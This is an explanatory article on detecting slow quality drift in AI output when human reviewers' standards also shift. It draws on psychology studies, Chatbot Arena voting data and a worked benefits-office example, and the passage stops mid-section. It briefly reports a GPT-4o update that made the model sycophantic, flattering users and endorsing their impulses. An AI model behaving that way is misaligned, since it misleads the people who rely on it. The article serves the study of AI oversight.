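# Detecting Slow Drift in AI Output When Reviewers' Standards Also Move

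## What reviewers of AI output measure and what can move

Organizations that use an AI system for routine writing, coding or case work usually have people check some of what it produces. A reviewer reads an item and judges it on its own against a standard, giving an absolute verdict such as "acceptable" or 7 out of 10. Managers watch the average of these verdicts to decide whether to keep the system, change it or replace it. Unlike a factory inspector, who uses a gauge, the reviewer relies on a remembered idea of good work.

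*Output drift* is a gradual change in the quality, style or values of what an AI system produces. *Reviewer drift* is a gradual change in the remembered standard a reviewer applies, so that the same output gets a different score later. Either one changes the average score, so the average alone does not show which of them caused the change.

Suppose an AI drafts letters for a benefits office, telling claimants what the office has decided and what they can do about it. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use* lists letter writing among the repetitive tasks that automation helps its staff complete, and *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of generative AI in this kind of work. In the invented office, reviewers score 100 letters a week from 0 to 10. Scores of individual letters have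 a standard deviation of 2, so the weekly mean has a standard error of 0.2 points (2 divided by the square root of 100), called sigma from here on. Sigma is the typical gap between the mean of the 100 letters and the mean the office would get by scoring every letter. True quality falls by 0.02 points (0.1 sigma) a week, or about one point a year.

### Small faults in large numbers

A drop of 0.02 points is invisible in any one letter, and even a clumsy letter usually leads to nothing worse than a phone call from the claimant, but the harm adds up over many letters. Suppose that quality starts at an average of 7, that scores follow a bell curve, and that a letter below 5 is likely to mislead the person who gets it. At the start, about 16 letters in 100 fall below 5. After a one-point decline, about 31 do. An office that sends 10,000 letters a month would then be sending about 1,500 more misleading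 letters a month than a year earlier, though none of them would look alarming to a reviewer.

The same arithmetic applies to much larger systems. The startup Oumi, working for the New York Times, checked 4,326 Google searches and found the AI-written answers correct 91 percent of the time, up from 85 percent four months before. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, that still means millions of wrong answers every hour. Google objected that the test questions contain errors and do not resemble what people search for, and Oumi's checker was an AI model that can make mistakes. These are fair objections to the 91 percent figure, but at Google's search volume even a much lower error rate would leave a very large number of wrong answers.

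*Low stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives a definition that fits such work. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average behavior over long periods matters. Christiano argues that mistakes are tolerable in such a setting because people can keep collecting data and retraining the system before anything irreversible happens. This works only if someone notices that the average is getting worse. Christiano warns that things can still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" where people cannot understand what the system is doing. The benefits office has a milder version of this problem because its reviewers understand every letter, but each week's loss is too small to see.

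Reading more carefully would not help reviewers much. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) separates the question "Is this answer good?" from "Has the system's behavior changed?", and reviewing single items addresses only the first. Even if the reviewers' standard stays fixed, a declining system's weekly mean is below the previous week's about 53 percent of the time, against 50 percent for a system that is not declining. A letter picked at random after a full year of decline still beats a letter from the start about 36 times in 100. Only the weekly means, compared over many months, separate clearly, and by the end of the year they are about five sigma from where they started.

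### Drift, sudden breaks, and what drifts

A sudden break has an identifiable date. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and within two days it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Output drift has no such clear date. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports both patterns in chatbots that were asked the same political questions day after day. Over 25 days, the scores from Gemini, Sonnet and two settings of Opus drifted by 0.46 to 0.62 points, averaged over the questions. Mistral's drift reached 1.0 because the system behind it changed. Some of the slower movement may come from the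 news, since the chatbots could search the web in the weeks before an election.

Several small breaks can add up to something that looks like drift. Between March 4 and April 16, 2026, Anthropic made three separate changes that lowered the quality of its coding tool, Claude Code. Each affected different users on a different schedule, and the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user feedback. Someone who sees only one noisy average a week can hardly tell several small breaks from gradual drift. The distinction becomes useful later, when an engineer looks for the cause, because a break happens on a specific date.

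AI output can also drift in quality, style or values. Quality drift changes how well the output does its job. For example, more of the office's letters might leave out the appeal deadline. Style drift changes length, tone or wording while the content stays as good as before. Value drift changes what the system favors or is willing to do, as when the letters begin to discourage claimants from appealing. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, defines disposition drift as any change in a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. This definition covers much of value drift.

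People can mistake one kind of change for another. Before the GPT-4o update went out, some of OpenAI's expert testers worried about its tone and style, and some felt that the model was slightly off, but nobody in that round explicitly flagged sycophancy. They had taken a change in values for a change in manner. A single overall score adds to the confusion because it can stay the same while its components change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts on two dimensions of alignment but no change in the overall score across seven. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes something similar in a model whose version was supposedly fixed, where one component of its bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same. The benefits office's 0-to-10 score covers only quality, so it avoids this problem but doesn't measure values.

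### Where output drift comes from

The cause that users can do least about is a model update under an unchanged name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two tests of ChatGPT-5 under one model name. In August the model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviors as positive ones, and by early October the ratio had reversed. A different team ran the August test, so differences in procedure may account for part of the gap. Behavior can also change under a name that includes a date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) sent identical prompts to the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026, asking it to decide on an investment in a startup. The pitch stayed the same except for the founder's university and name, which signalled gender and origin. The pattern of bias had changed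 between the two dates (p = 0.005 for nine effects tested together), though nothing in the replies indicated this. No single effect passed the strictest test on its own, so the evidence supports a change in the overall pattern but not in any particular effect. A rerun five weeks later showed no further detectable change.

An update can also make a model worse. *The Moving Target* (2026) follows open-source chat models through 40 updates from one generation to the next, and nearly half of them lowered the score on tests of trustworthiness.

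Changes to prompts and settings can also change output without anyone noticing. One of Anthropic's three changes lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude Code does before it answers. Another added a line to its standing instructions that capped the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from that line, but a broader set of tests later found a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. An office that edits its own letter template runs the same risk. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that, after an unannounced update, sometimes fails to follow an instruction to list non-stop flights first. No error message appears, and staff work out what has happened only after satisfaction scores have been falling for weeks.

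Training on the system's own output is a third source. Kaplan notes that developers increasingly feed a model's filtered outputs back into its training. If the benefits office trained its system on the letters its reviewers approve, a softer standard would make the current system look better than it is and also let weaker letters into the training material, lowering the quality of the next version.

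Finally, the mix of tasks can change while the system stays the same. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an AI that conducts job interviews. The share of interviews for software roles rose from 17 to 27 percent over the study's first two months. Similarly, if a new rule brought a benefits office many complicated overpayment cases, the average quality of its AI's output would fall, but repairing the AI would be the wrong response.

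### What a weekly average contains

A short equation holds all of this together. For week *t*,

average score = output quality + reviewer leniency + sampling noise, or S(t) = Q(t) + L(t) + e(t).

Q(t) is the true average quality of that week's letters. L(t) is the reviewers' leniency, the number of points by which they score above a fixed standard, and it is negative when they are strict. e(t) is the noise from scoring 100 letters instead of all of them, and its typical size is sigma. Zhang and Esposito use the same equation with *severity* in place of leniency. Severity is how much lower one reviewer scores than another on the same work, so it is leniency with the sign reversed. They treat each reviewer's severity as constant, but here leniency is a function of *t* because it can change over time.

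Scoring more letters reduces only the noise. With 400 letters a week, sigma would fall to 0.1 and the office would know the sum of Q and L twice as precisely, but it would know no more about either one separately. If Q(t) were higher by any amount and L(t) lower by the same amount, every weekly score would be the same. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that no amount of this kind of data can separate Q from L.

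Suppose the office's average score stays at 7 all year. The quality of the letters may have stayed at 7 while the reviewers held their standard. It may also have fallen to 6 while the reviewers became a point more lenient, or risen to 8 while they became a point stricter. All three histories would produce the same 52 weekly averages. A control chart, which is a running plot of scores with limits that signal when a process has probably changed, can't distinguish them because it plots the sum of quality and reviewer leniency.

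The shape of the score curve is not a reliable way to tell whether the software or its reviewers changed. Using it that way means assuming that software changes in jumps and people change gradually, which the scores can't establish and which is easily wrong. In Zhang and Esposito's data, a second reviewer joined in May and scored the same batches of interviews 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but after they adjusted for who scored what, the rise was 0.102 a month. The interviewing agent had been improving while its raw scores stayed flat. Zhang and Esposito could make this correction because the two reviewers had worked on the same batches. The corrected figure still assumes that the reviewers' standards held, because, as Zhang and Esposito acknowledge, a shift shared by both reviewers would be "indistinguishable"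 from movement in the agent.

Using an AI judge, a language model that scores an AI system's output, does not remove L(t) from the equation. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used GPT-4o as the judge and was run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June under the same dated model name. The judge strongly influenced the agents it evaluated in May but had no influence in any June run. The paper attributes this change to a silent update. Although this is only one case, it shows that keeping the same model name does not guarantee that the judge's behavior stays the same.

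With two things that can each go up or down, there are four combinations.

| Output quality | Reviewers' standard | Average score | Likely conclusion from the scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises (stricter) | Flat if the changes are equal; otherwise follows the larger | No progress, or even a decline |
| Rises | Falls (softer) | Rises by both amounts | More progress than there was |
| Falls | Rises (stricter) | Falls by both amounts | A worse decline than there was |
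| Falls | Falls (softer) | Flat if the changes are equal; otherwise follows the larger | Nothing changed, or even progress |

When quality and standard move in opposite directions, the scores overstate the change in quality but show its direction correctly. If the benefits office's reviewers became stricter by 0.02 points a week while the letters lost 0.02, the average would drop two points in a year, and someone would investigate. The scores can hide a change when quality and standard rise or fall together. If the reviewers instead softened by 0.02 points a week, the average would stay flat while the letters got worse. If they softened by only 0.015, the average would fall by a quarter of a point in a year, little more than one sigma. Scores can also show a change that did not happen. If the letters stayed the same while the reviewers became stricter by 0.02 a week, the average would fall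 by one point in a year.

The office needs more than the weekly stream to tell these histories apart. It could use anchors, which are unchanged items that reviewers score again at intervals. The need is greater if reviewers' standards tend to follow the output than if they move independently of it, because misleading combinations of changes in output and standards are then the ones to expect.

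## How a reviewer's reference point follows recent output

People judge things largely by comparing them with similar things they have seen recently. A reviewer who gives a letter 7 out of 10 is comparing it with a *reference point*, a level of quality held in mind. That level comes mostly from other letters, so it can fall if those letters get worse. Psychologists studied this kind of adjustment for decades before there was AI output to review, and their two main theories differ on what a person compares an item with.

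### Adaptation level

Harry Helson, an American psychologist, began by studying color vision. The gray that looks neutral depends on the other surfaces in view and the light on them, and Helson looked for a rule that would predict it. The rule also worked for many other judgments, such as how heavy a lifted weight feels. *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (2018) traces the rule's spread from the study of vision into psychology and then economics.

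According to *adaptation-level theory*, a person judging a series of things has a neutral value for them, called the adaptation level. Things above this level seem heavy, bright or good, and things below it seem the opposite. Helson calculated the level as a weighted average of the items being judged, their background and what remains of earlier experience. He used logarithms, which suit weights and light, but an ordinary average is enough for scores from 0 to 10.

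In the benefits office, this average covers many letters, so one bad letter hardly lowers it, but a year of slightly worse letters can lower it nearly as much as the quality of the letters has fallen. A letter of quality 6 then seems ordinary to a reviewer who would have marked it down a year earlier.

Helson's theory correctly predicts the direction in which judgments shift, even when they are fairly abstract. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* describes an experiment in which people judged how frequent something was in a display. They judged the same frequency to be higher when the other frequencies in the series were low, as the theory predicts. But their judgments also changed with how widely the frequencies were spread, which an average does not measure.

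### Range and rank

Allen Parducci's *range-frequency theory*, published in 1965, drops the single average. A person compares an item with the whole set of items in mind, in two ways at once: how far the item lies between the worst and the best, and how many of the others it beats. The rating, from 0 to 1, is a weighted mix of the two:

rating = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R = (item − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

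F = (rank − 1) / (number of items − 1), with ranks counted from the worst.

The weight w is how much the range counts in the rating. The table below shows how one unchanged answer of quality 5 is rated among four sets of outputs, with equal weights (w = 0.5). The last column gives the corresponding figure in Helson's theory, which is the distance between the answer and the average of the set.

| Outputs in mind | R | F | Rating of the answer | Distance from the average |
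|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | +1.0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +2.0 |
| 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | about 0.23 | −1.6 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6, 6 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +1.0 |

When every output around it gets a point worse, the same answer goes from good to the best in the group. Among much better outputs, it becomes nearly the worst, which is how an unchanged system can seem to decline. Both theories predict these shifts. Their predictions differ in the last row, where the average is the same as in the first row but the rating is lower because more of the outputs are better than the answer.

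Niedrich, Sharma and Wedell (2001), in *Reference price and price perceptions*, tested the theories against each other on shoppers' judgments of prices. Range-frequency theory accounted for effects that the others could not, which suggests that people compare a price with particular prices they know rather than with a typical one. People also seemed to give extreme prices more weight when they remembered the comparison prices than when they saw them on display. If that carries over to text, a few very good or very bad letters could influence a reviewer for a long time. Adding one remembered letter of quality 6 to the set 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 lowers the answer's rating from 1.0 to 0.8.

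Under this formula, if all the letters lose a point and the reviewer has only recent letters in mind, every distance and rank stays the same, and so does the weekly average rating. For example, the average rating is 0.5 for both outputs 2 to 6 and outputs 1 to 5. A reviewer who judged exactly this way would rank the week's letters correctly, but the scores would carry no information about the letters' general level.

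### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical proposals

Reviewers usually try to keep their standard steady, but the formula doesn't show whether they can. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues tested this in seven experiments on Harvard students, reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). In the basic version, students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and said whether each was blue. The colors ranged from very purple to very blue, and at first half of the dots came from the blue end. For some students, that share began to fall after 200 dots and was 6 percent from the 351st dot on. By the end, these students were more likely to call a dot between purple and blue "blue" than they had been at the start. Students who saw a constant mix judged such dots the same way throughout.

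Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. When examples of something become rare, people expand the concept to include cases they used to exclude. The participant counts in the table include the comparison groups, which saw a constant mix.

| What participants judged | Participants | Share of target items | Late verdicts compared with early ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dot blue? | 21 | 50% to 6% | More middling dots called blue |
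| The same, with a warning that blue dots would become rarer | 39 | 50% to 6% | More middling dots called blue |
| The same, with some told, or told and paid, to be consistent | 91 | 50% to 6% | More middling dots called blue in every group |
| The same, with a gradual or an abrupt fall | 37 | 50% to 6% | More middling dots called blue, equally in both groups |
| The same, with blue dots becoming more common | 22 | 6% to 50% | Fewer middling dots called blue |
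| Is this face a threat? | 48 | 50% to 6% | More middling faces called a threat |
| Should this research proposal go ahead? | 84 | 33% to 4% | More ambiguous proposals rejected |

The experiment with research proposals comes closest to reviewing text. Students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals of about 25 words each. The researchers had sorted the proposals beforehand using ratings from several hundred other people. An ambiguous proposal might be to give volunteers a plant that causes itching but is described as a remedy for it. Once plainly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones than they had at first.

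Warning people did not prevent the shift, and neither did asking them to answer consistently. In the statistical model's units, which are meaningful only for comparison, the shift measured 22 with no instruction, 28 when students were told to answer the same way each time, and 15 when the five most consistent students would also get $10. The shift with the $10 offer was about 30 percent smaller than with no instruction. A small chance of $10 is a weak incentive, and a professional with more at stake might do better, but a memo reminding reviewers to be consistent looks like a poor remedy.

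When blue dots became more common in an experiment by Levari and colleagues, students became stricter about what counts as blue. If reviewers respond the same way, they will excuse mildly bad letters as bad letters become more common, which would hide an AI system's decline. Levari and colleagues tested an increase only with dots, on 22 people. In their experiments with faces and proposals, the targets became rarer, which corresponds to an AI system that improves while its reviewers start to object to smaller faults.

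### Why the concept moves, and when it does not

One explanation is range-frequency theory, in which a rating is a weighted average of an item's position in the range and its rank among the items seen. With an even mix of colors, a dot in the middle of the scale is bluer than half of the others. When only 6 percent of the dots are from the blue end, the same dot is bluer than 94 percent of them. Its position in the range stays the same because very blue dots still appear occasionally, but with equal weights its rating rises from 0.5 to 0.72. A student who says "blue" to anything above 0.5 would now start saying it about a third of the way along the scale instead of halfway.

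The explanation also implies a way to cancel the effect. If the rare blue dots include some that are bluer than any before, the middling dot lies further from the top of the range, which offsets its gain in rank. Levari tried this in a 2022 paper, *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*. According to Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), stretching the range reduced or removed the shift. This is good evidence for the theory, but not conclusive. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two new experiments that replicated the color shift, and a rival model, in which people keep readjusting a cut-off, predicted its size and timing as well.

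Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback can reverse the shift. When the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 percent, people who got no feedback called more middling dots blue, as before. People who were told after every answer whether they had been right called fewer dots blue. Both groups could still tell bluer dots from less blue ones about equally well, and only their cut-off for calling a dot blue had moved. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often, take this for their own mistake and compensate.

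A reviewer in the benefits office could easily do the same. Someone used to rejecting about 16 letters in 100 might keep rejecting 16 when 31 deserve it. Reviewers seldom learn whether a verdict was right, and when they do, it may be weeks later, through a complaint. Lyu and colleagues note that nobody knows what effect late or partial feedback has. Practice with feedback seems to help for a while. In their second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had just finished a session with feedback showed no shift in the next session, which had none.

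Reviewers may respond differently to hidden faults than to matters of degree. People who search for a rare target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage, become less willing to report one and miss more of them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* pools 62 such results and finds that people's cut-off for reporting a target shifts roughly in proportion to the change in prevalence, and that feedback makes the shift larger. Checking whether a letter leaves out the appeal deadline is more like searching luggage than naming a color. So as letters improve, a reviewer could become fussier about tone while getting worse at catching missing deadlines.

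The effect also seems to depend on who is judging and what they are judging. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners showed no shift in either direction without feedback, so training may protect experts to some extent. Albrecht and Spektor point out that the effect seems to occur in judgments of women's body size but not of men's. Svoboda and Metskas (2024), in *Report #11*, reran the main experiment on women's bodies and faulted the original for not discussing what two non-significant results meant for its overall claims. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* is a call for collaborators on a new replication of the 2018 experiments. The color result is the best established of those experiments, while the ethics result, which matters more here, has much less evidence behind it.

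Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. The network's judgments shifted in the opposite direction from people's, and it recognized only 61 percent of the rare items when the mix was uneven. This fits the results of Lyu and colleagues, because a network trained on correct labels gets constant feedback. The result is weak evidence about AI judges, because the network had a single hidden unit and did not process language.

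### Slow adaptation and the item just seen

A letter can also look better only because the previous one was terrible. This effect, called momentary contrast, is easy to confuse with a moving reference point because both make a verdict depend on other items, but the two have very different effects on a weekly average.

Suppose a reviewer adds to each score a fifth of the difference in quality between that letter and the previous one. A letter two points better than the previous one then scores 0.4 points too high. Over a week of 100 letters, nearly all of these errors cancel, because each letter's quality is added when that letter is scored and subtracted when the next one is. The total error is a fifth of the difference between the week's last letter and the letter that preceded the week's first. Even if that difference is four points, the errors add up to 0.8 points, which raises the weekly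 mean by 0.008 points.

A reference point formed over weeks of reading hardly affects the comparison between two neighboring letters, but it shifts the whole week's scores together. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found this pattern among people comparing chatbots, who became harsher over the months but not right after seeing a strong model. The experiments with dots are less clear about lasting shifts because they ended within one sitting. Albrecht and Spektor consider it an open question whether a concept changes permanently or only while the unusual mix lasts. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study, the prevalence of disease in one set of skin images affected decisions about the next set, which suggests some persistence, but over minutes rather than months.

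### The adapting reviewer

A small model shows how much decline such a reviewer could miss. Let r(t) be the reference point in week *t* and Q(t) the true quality of the letters, both equal to 7 at the start. Each week the reference point moves a fraction *a* of the way toward current output:

r(t+1) = r(t) + a × (Q(t) − r(t))

The reviewer reports the gap between the letters and the reference point, g(t) = Q(t) − r(t). Letters as good as usual get the usual 7, so the score is 7 + g(t). Now let quality fall by *d* points every week. Subtracting the new reference point from the new quality gives

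g(t+1) = (1 − a) × g(t) − d

The gap stops changing when g(t+1) = g(t), which happens at g = −d/a. From then on, the reference point falls as fast as the letters do and stays a fixed distance above them.

In the benefits office, *d* is 0.02. With *a* = 0.4, the score is 0.02 points low after one week, 0.032 after two and 0.046 after five, and it settles at 0.05 points low. At the end of the year, true quality is 5.96, the reference point is 6.01 and the score is 6.95. The score is therefore 0.99 points above true quality. This gap is L(t), the reviewers' leniency, which in this model equals the distance the reference point has fallen. The score's shortfall of 0.05 is a quarter of sigma, the ordinary noise in a weekly mean.

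A rate of 0.4 a week would not feel fast to the reviewer. At 100 letters a week, each letter moves the reference point by about half a percent of the gap between them. A letter four points below the usual level moves it by 0.02 points.

Slower adaptation hides less, as the next table shows for the same decline.

| Fraction *a* per week | Time to close half of a gap | Shortfall at which scores settle | Shortfall after 52 weeks |
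|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed standard) | never | none, keeps growing | 1.04 |
| 0.02 | 34 weeks | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 14 weeks | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 7 weeks | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 10 days | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 (last week's letters only) | within a week | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The settled shortfall, d/a, depends on how fast quality is falling, not on how far it has fallen. If the decline stopped after a year, the score would return to 6.99 in three weeks even though the letters were still a point worse than before, and a manager could mistake that for a recovery. If quality instead dropped by a full point overnight, the score would be 6.0 that week, then 6.4, 6.6 and 6.8, and the office would notice if it looked at the scores within the month. A rolling baseline, which a computer recalculates from recent scores, follows the same arithmetic.

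The model also applies to a system that does not change. Suppose the office's own letters account for three quarters of the reviewers' reference point, and the rest comes from other AI writing they see at home, which improves by 0.04 points a week. The reference point then rises by about 0.01 points a week. After a year, the office's letters score about half a point lower, even though their quality is the same.

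### What the model takes for granted

Most of this rests on assumptions that nobody has tested on people who review AI output. The updating rule is the simplest available, a running average in which older weeks count for less and less. *Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) discusses the mathematical forms commonly used for adaptation, and a different form could change the results here. For example, a reference point that rose faster than it fell would hide less of a decline and make reviewers quicker to find fault with an unchanged system.

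The value 0.4 is an illustration. Levari and colleagues measured shifts over hundreds of quick decisions, so we can't calculate a weekly rate from their results. They also changed how common the clear cases were, whereas in the benefits office every letter gets slightly worse.

The strongest assumption is that the reviewer reports only the gap. Real reviewers usually have written criteria, and some of these, such as whether a letter gives the appeal deadline, hardly depend on comparison. If a fifth of the score came from criteria that never moved, the average would fall by about 0.25 points after a year instead of 0.05. That is still only a quarter of the true decline, but it grows with time, so a patient observer could detect it.

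The model also leaves out noise in the reference point. A reference point formed from 100 letters a week varies by chance, which would raise the noise in the reported scores from 0.20 to about 0.22. The model treats the reviewers as one person, but in a real office some adapt faster than others, and people leave. If a new reviewer arrives with a standard formed elsewhere, the average score can jump in a week when the letters haven't changed.

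## Evidence that people judging AI change their standards

Chatbot Arena is a free public website for comparing AI chatbots. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models side by side, and then picks the better one, calls it a tie, or presses a button marked "both are bad." The site shows the models' names only after the vote. The votes include two kinds of judgment. "Both are bad" is an absolute verdict, because it means neither answer was good enough. Choosing one answer over the other is a *relative verdict*, a judgment of which of two items seen together is better.

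Chen and colleagues used the site's public voting record to test whether people's standards change. They kept only votes on pairs of unchanged models, which were either dated versions that the vendor promises not to alter, such as gpt-4-0314, or open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They dropped 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that could point to a different model from one month to the next. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, from May 2023 to August 2024.

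### The same models, judged more harshly

The site kept adding better models and retiring old ones, so a simple monthly average would mix changes in the models with changes in the voters. Chen and colleagues compared each pair only with itself:

share of "both are bad" votes for pair *p* in month *t* = α(p) + β × t

Each pair of models has its own level, α(p), so a weak pair that always draws many rejections doesn't affect the trend, and neither does a change in which pairs the site shows most often. β is the monthly change in verdicts on the same two models.

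The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 percent and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. Most pairs were on the site for only a few months, so this trend combines many short, overlapping periods. But fourteen pairs drew at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-2023 and 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and their overall share went from 15.5 to 23.3 percent.

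The relative verdicts, by contrast, showed no trend in 2024. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two times in three, and that share changed by 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). If voters had become careless, it would have moved toward one half. The share did fall by about nine points in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, so the ranking was steady only from about December 2023.

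Models improved across the whole site. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers 19.4 percent of the time at the start and 20.6 percent at the end. Reviewers who adapt would produce this pattern, because their scores stay almost flat when their standards rise along with steady improvement.

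Suppose the benefits office's reviewers changed at the same speed. They start by rejecting letters that score below 5, about 16 in 100. After a year at 1.71 percentage points a month, they would reject about 36 in 100 of the same letters, which means their cut-off would have risen from 5 to about 6.3. A manager who saw only the rejection rate could conclude that the letters had become 1.3 points worse.

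### Questions, servers and buttons

Harsher votes on unchanged models could also come from harder questions, changes in how companies run the models, or changes to the website. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in 28 ways. The trend was positive in all 28 and statistically significant in 27. The table shows a selection of these results.

| Votes counted, or allowance made | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) | Standard error |
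|---|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Allowing for each question's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 | 0.15 |
| Easy single questions in English | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Questions that recurred often | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Open-weight models only | 2.12 | 0.29 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
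| Within periods between major changes to the page | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| Within periods between any changes to the page | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Without the final week, when traffic surged | 1.56 | 0.17 |

The effect of the questions is the hardest part to settle because the record contains no text. It does include difficulty labels, which a language model assigned afterward using the same written criteria for every question, and adjusting for them hardly changes the trend. Unrecorded features of the questions could still cancel the trend. They would need 36 times the influence of the recorded features under a common assumption about how much a complete description of the questions could explain, but only 2.7 times under a much looser assumption. The row for recurring questions comes closest to a test with fixed questions, but its margin of error is too wide to rule out zero.

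"Unchanged" is also slightly too strong for some of the models. Chen and colleagues checked answer length for 40 models and found it stable in only eight. Answers from one open-weight model, llama-3-70b-instruct, grew about 6 percent longer each month. The model's files didn't change, so either the company running it changed a setting or people began asking for things that need longer answers. Among models with stable answer length, the trend is about two thirds of the main figure. These models cover a different set of months, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of server changes. Still, the drift in judgment may be closer to one point a month than to 1.7.

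Changes to the website are a less likely explanation. Its programmers changed the voting page 56 times in the period, and eleven of those changes were major. Votes jumped no more at the major changes than at arbitrary comparison dates.

### Regular voters and newcomers

The trend on Arena was slightly steeper when each voter was compared only with their own earlier votes, at 1.90 points a month among 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, it was 2.30 points a month, though from only 11,642 votes. Ratings of a fixed product often fall because enthusiasts arrive first and harder-to-please customers follow, but a change in who votes can't be the whole explanation for a trend that also appears within individual voters.

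A "voter" here is a network address. Several people in one household or office can share an address, and one person can have several, so these results follow individuals only roughly.

Chen and colleagues found that later newcomers were harsher too. Among the first recorded votes from each address, the share choosing "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points for each month later that the voter arrived. Since these were first votes, most of the voters must have formed their higher standards elsewhere, perhaps by using other AI products. They may also have been different kinds of people from the early arrivals. Experience on the site also seems to raise standards, since voters with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters in the same month.

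The previous comparison had no such effect. When the better model in a voter's last comparison was rated 100 points higher, the voter's next vote was 0.11 points less likely to be "both are bad" (standard error 0.09). The site chooses which models a voter sees, so this is a fair test of momentary contrast. The result fits a reference point that builds up over many encounters, as in adaptation-level theory.

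It is clear that voters became harsher, but less clear why. In the simple model that Chen and colleagues use, a voter rejects both answers when the better one seems to fall below a threshold. That threshold may have risen, or voters may have learned to read more closely and notice faults they used to miss, so the same answer seemed worse. Both changes would produce the same votes. But in the benefits office, a reviewer who has started to demand warmer letters needs a different response from one who has learned to spot a missing appeal deadline.

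The cause of the change is just as hard to isolate. The average strength of the models on Arena rose almost linearly over time, so any other influence that grew over those months would fit the votes equally well. The data also end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards have kept pace with the great improvement in models since then or leveled off.

### Borrowing a correction from other models

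If voters become harsher toward all models at the same time, votes on some models can help correct the votes on others. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 unchanged models with many votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift in the "both are bad" rate from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that shift from the model's own rate. For example, if the rate for the other pairs was five points above its starting level in June, the model's June rate was lowered by five points.

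Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19. Three models had significant upward trends and one had a significant downward trend. Each model's correction was estimated without using its own votes, so the method could not succeed simply by fitting those votes.

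The correction removes anything that affects all models equally, including questions that got harder for every model, so its success is not further evidence that the voters changed. This hardly matters when deciding whether one model has declined, because a shift shared by all the models is no reason to blame that one. The benefits office could not copy the method directly because it has only one system, while Arena had dozens of unchanged models in front of the same public every month.

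### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, studied experts judging work in their own field, whereas Arena's voters were anonymous visitors with nothing at stake. Sixty-three researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas in each of two sessions, days to weeks apart. An AI wrote six of the ideas. The seventh came from a published paper close to the researcher's own work and was rewritten in the same format as the others. This idea appeared in both sessions without warning.

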